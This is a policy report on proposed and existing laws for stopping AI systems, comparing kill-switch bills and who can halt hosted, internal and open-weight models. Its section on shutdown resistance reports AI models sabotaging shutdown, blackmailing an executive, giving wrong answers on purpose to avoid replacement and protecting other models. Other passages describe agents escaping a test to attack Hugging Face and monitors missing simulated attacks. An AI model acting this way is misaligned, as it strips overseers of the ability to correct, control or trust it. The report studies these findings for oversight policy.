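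Only the change on risk would bring the June case under the bill, and it would expand the Secretary's power much more than the other changes. The Secretary could shut down a model that had not yet done anything wrong, based on a prediction. Congress would need to decide how much evidence such a prediction requires, which is what Lieu and his colleagues asked Lutnick about in June.

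## What a shutdown order can and cannot reach

Even an order that met every condition in the bill would work only on computers that the company controls or can get someone else to switch off. The government would have no switch of its own. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that a shutdown would still depend on private companies' cooperation.

Stopping inference prevents an agent from choosing its next step, but someone can also stop the agent without touching the model. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, points out that the program carrying out the model's commands is ordinary software, so revoking its passwords, closing its account or cutting its connection will stop it whatever the model produces. Perez concludes that the developer, the business using the agent and the owner of the computers can each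 stop only part of the system.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers its developer runs or rents | The developer | Hours, once it decides to | The weights, its other models and whatever agents have already done |
| A cloud company's own AI service | The cloud company, usually at the developer's request | Probably hours if both cooperate | The cloud company's copy of the weights |
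| Inside the developer, under test | The developer | Seconds for a known job, weeks for every copy | Saved versions, and files or accounts that agents left elsewhere |
| Anywhere, after the developer publishes the weights | Each person or company running a copy | Possibly never for all copies | Every copy that nobody has found |

### Models that companies host

The developer of a hosted model can stop it by refusing requests, without turning off any machines. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in under five hours and kept its others online. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) warns that there is no single plug to pull, because a powerful system runs across many computers. That objection applies more to cutting the power than to refusing requests, which a developer can do centrally.

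Refusing requests does not undo an agent's earlier work. The agent may have scheduled tasks or sent instructions that other programs will still carry out, and someone has to find and cancel each one. Perez compares this to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators stop equipment in a set order because an abrupt halt can cause an accident.

When a cloud company sells the model through its own service, the developer may need that company's help. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends that such a platform offer ways to slow access, suspend a customer, retire a model version and, in a catastrophe, close the whole platform. Four vendors offer some of these measures. Their retirement procedures are built around advance notice, but an emergency order needs a model withdrawn without it. Google's cloud does have special terms for revoking some models, including Claude Mythos and Fable.

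Cloud companies already have the technical ability to suspend accounts and refuse to run a model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The main gap is that customers can move to a provider in another country or to their own machines. A developer bound by the bill would also need a contract that lets it require other companies to stop running its model. Without one, it could shut down its own service while the same model kept running on another company's.

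The business that uses an agent can often act more precisely than either company. According to Axios, Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But the product can presumably block only credentials it manages, so it would not stop an agent from using passwords it had picked up elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

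### Models under test and copies outside the developer's control

Only the developer can stop a model it is testing internally. A victim such as Hugging Face can lock the agents out of its systems, but the agents keep running. OpenAI's stop system now halts a known job within 35 seconds, but in July the company needed weeks to find every copy of one model.

Someone also has to notice that something is wrong before the developer or the Secretary can stop it. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 with 40 simulated attacks, each run past the monitor ten times. According to Axios, the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and reliably caught only eight. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show how often ordinary misbehavior goes undetected.

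Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, an order to the developer can stop only the developer's own copy. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if a released model fits on a cluster no authority monitors, stopping people from running it could become effectively impossible. It also argues that a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely fit on such a cluster. If only a limited group had the weights, authorities might stop the weights from spreading but would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy.

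*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is more hopeful. Running an open-weight model at scale still requires specialized chips, usually in large data centers, which a government can reach. How much this helps depends on how many copies of the model a harmful use requires. Someone writing one piece of malicious code needs only one copy, but an attack by hundreds of agents, like the one on Hugging Face, needs much more computing power.

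A model that spread by itself would be even harder to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) says shutdown is relatively straightforward while a system stays inside data centers, but may not be feasible at all once copies run on personal computers. It suggests researching measures such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics with electromagnetic weapons. These measures could do more damage than many of the incidents the bill is meant to stop.

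The research organization RAND ran an exercise on such a case four times, with participants playing senior US security officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread as widely as the scenario assumed. Participants also wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Hugging Face had the same problem identifying who was responsible, on a small scale, in July, when it could not tell whose agents it was fighting.

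Some researchers want to build the shutdown switch into the chip. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, proposed chips that run only with valid authorization. One detailed design divides a chip into thousands of security blocks, each of which would disable an essential part unless it kept receiving authorization. Ansari says this still needs research and development. It also would not affect chips people already own.

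### What stopping a model costs

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex for about 34 minutes. Some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India. Presumably many more people were affected, since most users don't report an outage.

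SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to its "impacted compute partners." The three companies have not identified a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or was caused by a hidden shared dependency. Either way, a business that keeps a second AI supplier as a backup has reason to check whether both suppliers depend on the same data center.

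The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was narrower but lasted 18 days. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cybersecurity and technology customers. NEPIC, a British industry group, complains that the order cut off the United Kingdom without warning.

An earlier version from the same developer is probably the easiest backup. The customer's software already connects to that developer, and the chips that served the stopped model can run the older one. Automatic switching also exists already, as Fable 5 passes some questions to Opus 4.8. But the older version won't help if the order covers the whole model family or both versions have the same fault.

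TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises businesses to have another model ready to take over immediately. An order against the first developer would not shut off a competitor's model, but the competitor would need enough spare computing power for everyone who switched that day. No outside company could shut off an open-weight model that a customer runs itself. Either replacement needs testing beforehand, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another.

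The harm from a shutdown also depends on what the model is used for. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters can go back to typing them. If the model checks drug doses, the hospital needs pharmacists who still do those checks often enough to take over, and replacing the model with an untested older one could introduce new errors. The Secretary could allow time for a handover, but not if the model was carrying out an attack.

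In some cases, stopping the model would not end the emergency. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. The plants would still be down after the agent was halted and would take days to recover. The country would need reserve water more than a second AI model.

### Whether models resist being turned off

A shutdown order would be harder to carry out if the model resisted. In May 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested whether models would resist by giving them a series of basic math problems with a shutdown due before the end. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in nine of 100 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three, according to Palisade's figures as reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown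 mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary*.

Those runs contained no instruction to allow the shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that when Palisade added that instruction, o3's figure fell to seven and the Gemini and Claude figures fell to zero.

Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues then extended the test to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. The philosopher David Thorstad reviews the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. A request to allow shutdown in the user's message cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the user told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction."

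Clear instructions therefore explain much of the difference, but their placement also matters. Perez notes that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Developers would expect the opposite, because models are supposed to give the system prompt more weight.

Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how the shutdown was supposed to happen. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. If the models had been protecting themselves, that news should have made them resist more. However, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that Palisade saw more resistance after telling models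 they would never run again. An unfinished task and an unclear request still seem to explain the resistance in the math test better than self-preservation does.

Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task with nothing serious at stake, and that once the models were told to comply, it was mostly Grok 4 that still resisted shutdown. He does not dispute that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he argues that this is weak evidence for how future systems would behave in a catastrophe.

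Anthropic's 2025 tests put models under more pressure. In a simulated company, leading models learned that an executive planned to shut them down, and they blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs. But the scenario gave the models no way to keep their goals except harmful action. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) therefore concludes that such results cannot distinguish self-preservation from the effects of the scenario's design.

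Self-preservation also does not explain well the results of a 2026 working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz (described in Fortune, 2026). The researchers gave seven models a task that would shut down another AI model. Models acted to protect the other model, even though its survival did not obviously help their own.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest experiment, does more to separate the possible causes. It ran 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves the agent to carry out a decision about itself, such as accepting shutdown or handing its work to a replacement. Agents acted to preserve themselves in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the runs where agents did this, the outcome the person needed never happened.

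The headline figure also counts mild behavior. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a resistance rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person, as a cautious employee might. Agents showed about average resistance when asked to accept shutdown, the subject of most earlier tests. They resisted most, in 69% of runs, when asked to give up access or computing power.

Some comparisons suggest that agents act partly because of what will happen to them. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5% when the score had no such consequence. Across 12 scenarios, self-preservation blocked the outcome in 24% of runs when the agent faced permanent deletion and in 12% when it faced a restriction instead.

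Other comparisons suggest that models resist to protect the task or the people it serves. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Each of the three explanations is therefore probably right for some models and situations, and "self-preservation" is a misleading name for some of the behavior. Zhang and colleagues had one model play every human, and the simulated human stayed silent after handing over the decision, so models might comply more often with a real manager who repeated the request.

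For a shutdown order, the agent's motive matters less than whether stopping it requires its help. Agents blocked the outcome in 82% of the self-preserving runs when they had to take the final step themselves, but in fewer than half when the step would happen unless they interfered. A developer that cuts off inference from outside the agent doesn't need its cooperation, provided the agent has no access to the controls. OpenAI's agents came close to such access in July, when they gained administrator rights over some of the company's research systems.

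An agent that obeys too readily is also a problem. Perez cites one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had posed as its owner. A shutdown system has to check who is giving the command, or an attacker could use it to disable a hospital's or a power company's AI.

### Schneier's argument for defense

Bruce Schneier thinks policymakers are working on the wrong problem. In Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he calls kill switches futile, along with export controls, refusals, restricted access and pauses in research. He argues that most such measures apply only within national borders, and that most don't affect models people run on their own machines. He estimates that any American technical lead is now only a few months.

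His examples are Kimi K3, which he says rivals American models, and the Czech company Aisle. Aisle reproduced Mythos's results in finding software vulnerabilities with a smaller, cheaper model by using a better harness, the software that surrounds a model and directs its work. If a good harness can do that, attackers who lose access to the strongest hosted model keep more capability than one would expect from a ranking of models.

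Schneier concludes that defenders need the best AI available and that the US government should promise not to ban models with advanced hacking abilities. RAND researchers also favor preparation, though not necessarily as a replacement for control. Participants in the 2025 exercise wanted stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan before any crisis. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy.

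The argument about open models is strong when the danger comes from criminals. An order against OpenAI would not affect someone running Kimi K3 in another country, but it could take a hosted model away from defenders, as the export order did with Mythos 5 in June.

But the bill is mainly about systems that their own developers fail to control, and the existence of open models matters much less in those cases. Stopping the agents at OpenAI would have ended the attack on Hugging Face, no matter how many people had downloaded Kimi K3.

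If Schneier is right that open models are a few months behind, an order limited to the largest hosted systems would also cover the most capable ones. New abilities would then usually appear first in systems an American order can reach, and defenders would have those months to prepare. That advantage would disappear if open models caught up, or if the leading developer were outside the United States. Even then, the power to stop a company's own runaway system would be useful, and it would not prevent the government from spending more on defense.

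## Other laws and bills that let a government stop an AI system

California lawmakers tried to require a shutdown mechanism two years before Lieu and Moran did, and the European Union can already have a model taken off its market. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act has several competitors, the most important of which is the FRONTIER Act. Its section on emergency orders is longer than the whole of Lieu's draft, though people usually describe it as a bill about safety audits.

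### California's SB 1047 and the state laws after it

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have barred developers from training a large model until they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown." Lieu's draft imposes this duty only after a company sells access to a model and earns enough from it.

A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every covered model and derivative the developer controlled. If OpenAI's research prototype was large enough, OpenAI would have needed a way to stop it, even though the prototype had no customers. The duty would also have applied to models built from the prototype, the last of which OpenAI did not find until July 29.

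The duty covered only what a developer "controlled", so a developer that had published a model's weights did not have to be able to stop the copies that other people ran. This left a gap, but a duty to stop every copy would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights, because no developer that published them could have met it.

The developer would have decided when to use the switch. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state attorney general could have held a developer liable if a model it directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) adds that the bill would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and put duties on companies that supply computing power for training.

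Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only large and expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security." The Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024) quotes him as also objecting that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

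Neither of these is an objection to shutdown itself. The first applies equally to the AI Kill Switch Act, which has a $100 million threshold. The second looks weaker after July 2026, because a law that covered only high-risk uses would probably have missed OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

After the veto, states mostly turned to transparency and audits. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares recent laws on advanced models in California and New York with a similar one that the governor of Illinois was expected to sign. Only the Illinois law requires outside audits. Virginia has a law about independent auditors, but it imposes no requirements. Newsom's September order to study kill-switch rules suggests he has become more interested in the idea he vetoed.

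### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, power over general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model." It can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk in the EU. The clause on withdrawal doesn't include this condition, but any request must be "necessary and appropriate."

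Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office can open a formal dialogue with the provider. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if the provider offers to deal with the risk, the Commission can make the provider's commitments legally binding. A provider could keep its model on sale by agreeing to fix it. Anthropic made commitments to bring its models back in June, but only after it had withdrawn them.

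The Commission can fine a provider that refuses such a request. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, which equals 15 days of the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty for defying an order. The American penalty grows each day, so at its maximum it would exceed the EU's fine if the company defied an order for more than 15 days.

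The withdrawal power has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal technical talks the "first tool of choice" and says the Commission may use its formal powers when talks are not enough. No use of the withdrawal power is publicly known, but it is still new. A provider could challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts.

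The Commission can act before an incident, so it could respond to a worry like the one about Fable 5 in June. But withdrawal and recall make sense only for a model that is on the market. They would have done little about an unreleased prototype, and a model withdrawn in Europe could stay on sale elsewhere.

Article 14 of the AI Act will also require high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to let the person overseeing them interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. That person works for the business using the system, so the rule doesn't give the government a way to stop it.

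### The FRONTIER Act's audits

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill the same day. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had led a group of six House members who published a draft in June. FedScoop notes that the draft came out two days after a White House order asking companies for early access to their models. IAPP's *A View from DC* also connects the draft with the Illinois audit law, which the state's legislature had just passed.

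In the June draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It sorts developers into three groups, and each group also has the duties of the smaller ones:

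- **Frontier developers** have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model they release and tell the government about serious incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. They must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it.
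- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. They must hire a licensed auditor to judge whether their protections are adequate, and the auditor must report at least every six months.

The licensed audit is the more demanding of the two, because a company could pass the other by following a bad framework perfectly. It is also harder to do, because the auditor has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no accepted way to measure either.

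The company also chooses its own auditor. The bill requires auditors to be independent of the AI industry, and they can lose their licenses if models they have verified turn out not to be safe enough. But an auditor that misses a danger is immune from lawsuits over the resulting catastrophe unless willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

These audits cover models that a company uses only internally, and OpenAI's trouble began with such a model. An auditor with access to staff and records could have found that OpenAI's monitors did not cover its hacking tests.

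A developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once it has good reason to believe one has occurred, compared with 15 days in Lieu's draft. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include loss of control of a model, but the bill does not define "loss of control". On June 27, OpenAI discovered that agents were using the package store to reach other systems. If that counted as a critical safety incident, its report would have been due on June 30, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

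### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." This means a risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to do this by helping someone with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

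An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days, show the company the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it.
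3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must replace it with a final order that sets out the facts and reasons in writing.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only after making a new finding on the facts at that time.

Every order must state the criteria for ending it, and the Secretary must lift the order once the company meets them. A company can also apply for release and must get an answer within 14 days. Lieu's draft contains none of these provisions.

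Lieu's draft gives companies better early access to a judge, because they can go to the D.C. Circuit as soon as they receive an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, no court can review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. A company could lose its main product for 45 days before it got an ordinary court hearing. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so it would have ended before such a hearing.

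The FRONTIER Act would avoid both of the main obstacles to applying Lieu's draft to the break-in. Its section on orders has no exclusion for testing, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers. But its threshold for harm would have been hard to meet. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, as the definition requires, but they were looking for ways to pass a test. The Secretary would have had to show a real risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, perhaps by pointing to how many developers depend on Hugging Face.

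In the June case, the Secretary would have needed only evidence of the danger, not an incident. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available," so Anthropic could have cited its tests showing that weaker public models did the same tasks. A separate exemption for information that is already public is less helpful to Anthropic, because it applies only if someone can get the information from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). Commerce could argue from this condition that Congress did not want a company to excuse its model by pointing to another company's.

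An order would also be harder to evade than one under Lieu's draft. Unless the order excluded them, it would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint could therefore have come under an order against the prototype. An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer break it, which could include a cloud company. The maximum penalty is $10 million a day, half of Lieu's figure, but a person who willfully breaks an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

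The FRONTIER Act does not require companies to build a way to shut a model down. The Secretary could order a company to stop a model on a set timetable, but the company might not be able to locate every copy. Lieu's bill deals with this problem, so the two could work well together.

As written, though, the two bills conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such action only if it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's section on orders, and Lieu's draft does not. If Congress passed both, the Secretary of Homeland Security could probably still act on a lesser incident, such as a model that hid something from a monitor, but only the Secretary of Commerce could act on an imminent catastrophic risk. A court might let whichever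 law passed later prevail, but Congress could avoid the conflict by adding the reference to Lieu's draft.

The same clause would make it harder to repeat the June export order. A company could sue to block any restriction that was based substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk but did not follow the new procedure. Commerce might argue that an export order is based on a different danger, such as foreign intelligence services getting the model.

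Whitford (2026) reports in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that the sponsors reduced the bill's effect on state law after early criticism. The July text stops states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. It does not mention shutdown mechanisms in that list, so California could probably still require them.

OpenAI backed the bill in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

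### Testing before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models. Their bill, S. 2938, is older than the others in Congress. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025.

The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to provide information, including how they trained a model and how it works. The text at congress.wiki bars anyone who has not complied with these duties from deploying an advanced system, and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. A court would have less room to be lenient than under the other bills, which set maximum penalties.

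However, the ban on deployment depends on whether the developer has cooperated, not on how the model performed. A developer that gave the department everything it asked for could apparently release a model that had done badly in the tests. The department would know about the danger but would need another law to stop the release.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has called for the National Security Agency to test models before release. The agency's hacking expertise would make it well suited to judge a model like Mythos 5. But testing alone would not block a release, so a law based on his proposal would also need to specify who could do so and how a developer could appeal.

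### The proposed ban on superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, who had demanded OpenAI's logs in August, would go furthest. They announced it on September 3 and unveiled it on September 23. It still had no number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to file plans with the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing it. The ban would apply even if no incident had occurred, because it depends on what a system can do.

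*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines the banned systems to include any that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. News reports describe the banned systems more narrowly, as ones that exceed human abilities. Because the summary's definition includes systems that only match people, a court might find that some models already on sale meet it, depending on which people it compared them with and how many kinds of task it required.

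The bill also bans systems with what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics." According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive humans. In the UK test, Mythos 5 invented several people to get its code approved, so this ban could also apply to current models. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, but no one yet has a reliable way to remove an ability like deception from a model.

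This bill would have the department supervise the destruction of any system that counted as superintelligence, while Lieu's draft would require the company to keep the weights. Destruction would prevent a restart if no other copies existed, but a mistaken decision could not be reversed. The sponsors' summary contains no appeal procedure, which matters more for this bill than for any other.

The penalties are also the heaviest. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves it.

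The sponsors argue in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, that they are holding companies to their own promises. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" if its models became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic and Meta had made similar commitments. The sponsors say none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep their word. That was too strong even on September 3, since OpenAI had announced a two-week halt to some of its training in August. But OpenAI had decided for itself when that halt should end, which is the sponsors' better argument for a regulator.

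Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree even on milder rules.

### Checking before release or stopping afterward

| Law or bill | What triggers action | Who decides | Before or after harm | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | The developer's judgment, or harm or an imminent threat if the state sued | The developer, or a court | Either | The courts |
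| EU AI Act, Article 93 (applies since August 2026) | A breach of duties or a serious systemic risk | The European Commission | Before harm is possible, but the model is usually on the market | The EU's courts |
| FRONTIER Act emergency orders (introduced in July 2026) | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Before, from development onward | A hearing, then a federal court once the order is final |
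| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (in committee) | Deployment by a developer that has not cooperated with testing | The Secretary of Energy runs the tests | Before release | A court, if the developer contests the fine |
| Sanders and Casar's bill (unveiled in September 2026) | A system's abilities, or a lack of approval | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Before, from development onward | None in the sponsors' summary |
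| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced in July 2026) | A covered incident | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After an incident, even a harmless one | The Secretary or the D.C. Circuit |

A check before release can prevent harm without taking away a product people already use. But it also delays harmless models, and testers can miss problems, as the Commerce Department's testers apparently did with Fable 5.

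A check at release would also have missed OpenAI's prototype, because OpenAI never meant to release it and its agents did their damage during a test of its hacking abilities. A law that required more such tests without rules for containing them could make another escape more likely. Sanders and Casar would address this by requiring plans before development, and the FRONTIER Act would do so by auditing internal use.

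An order issued after an incident affects only the model that caused trouble, so it is much less of a burden in ordinary times. But someone has to notice the incident first, and in July OpenAI noticed only after the attack was over. An agency that has never examined a model would also have to judge quickly how dangerous it is and what a shutdown would break.

The FRONTIER Act addresses that problem best. A licensed auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary, who can stop the model, so the Secretary hears from someone who already knows the model. If Congress added Lieu's requirement to build and maintain a shutdown mechanism, the Secretary would also have some assurance that the company could carry out an order to stop.

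## Support, objections and progress in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would have to pass both chambers by January 3, 2027, to become law. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before the deadline. He will have a better chance in the next Congress, when Democrats will control the House and he will be their fourth-ranking leader.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

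Moran was the only cosponsor for almost eight weeks after the bill's introduction. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, joined on September 15, and nine more Democrats followed in October, according to congressional records. That gives the bill ten Democratic and two Republican cosponsors in the 435-member House. The records show no votes on it.

Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu said on November 9 Congress could pass the bill in the lame duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. That would be very fast. A committee normally holds a hearing and then a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. The Senate would still have to pass the same text. If the bill lapses, Lieu can reintroduce it in January, but it will get a new number and his cosponsors will have to sign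 on again.

House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair by acclamation on November 18. The job puts him in the leadership, though the Speaker and the majority leader have more say over which bills get a vote. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Lieu expects a Democratic House to hold more hearings and votes on AI. He also plans to release another bill, on AI safety, testing and disclosure, before the end of the year. A bill introduced in December would lapse within weeks too, so he is probably preparing it for the next Congress.

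Lieu told the same audience on December 1 that Congress should set broad standards and leave the details to agencies, because specific requirements may need revisiting as the technology changes. H.R. 9917 only partly follows this advice, because it fixes in statute the list of incidents that permit an emergency order. That list may well be the first part of the bill to go out of date, since it describes how models misbehave.

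Congress could also put some of Lieu's ideas into a larger bill. In August, three weeks before cosponsoring H.R. 9917, Subramanyam was trying to add AI containment language to the FRONTIER Act, the audit bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also wanted a markup in September. Containment presumably means keeping models inside their test environments. Such rules would complement a shutdown requirement because they would apply before a model escaped.

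Disagreement over state law has been an obstacle to combining the two bills. Lieu wants states to be able to add to the federal rules, and has said he would reject a bill that prevents them from doing so. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing certain additional duties on developers. But on November 19 Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. The sponsors had not turned the outline into bill text by the end of the month. If they do, Lieu will have one less reason to keep his bill separate, though Congress would still need to decide which department issues emergency orders.

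### A separate bill fails in the Senate

The closest Senate counterpart is John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. On September 16 Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance it, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the bill would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. It therefore covers only the less controversial half of what Lieu and Moran propose.

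Paul argued that a broad requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". That objection is weaker against H.R. 9917, whose revenue threshold exempts medical practices and small software companies. But a company that built a prescription tool on a rented model could still be covered if the tool earned $500 million a year.

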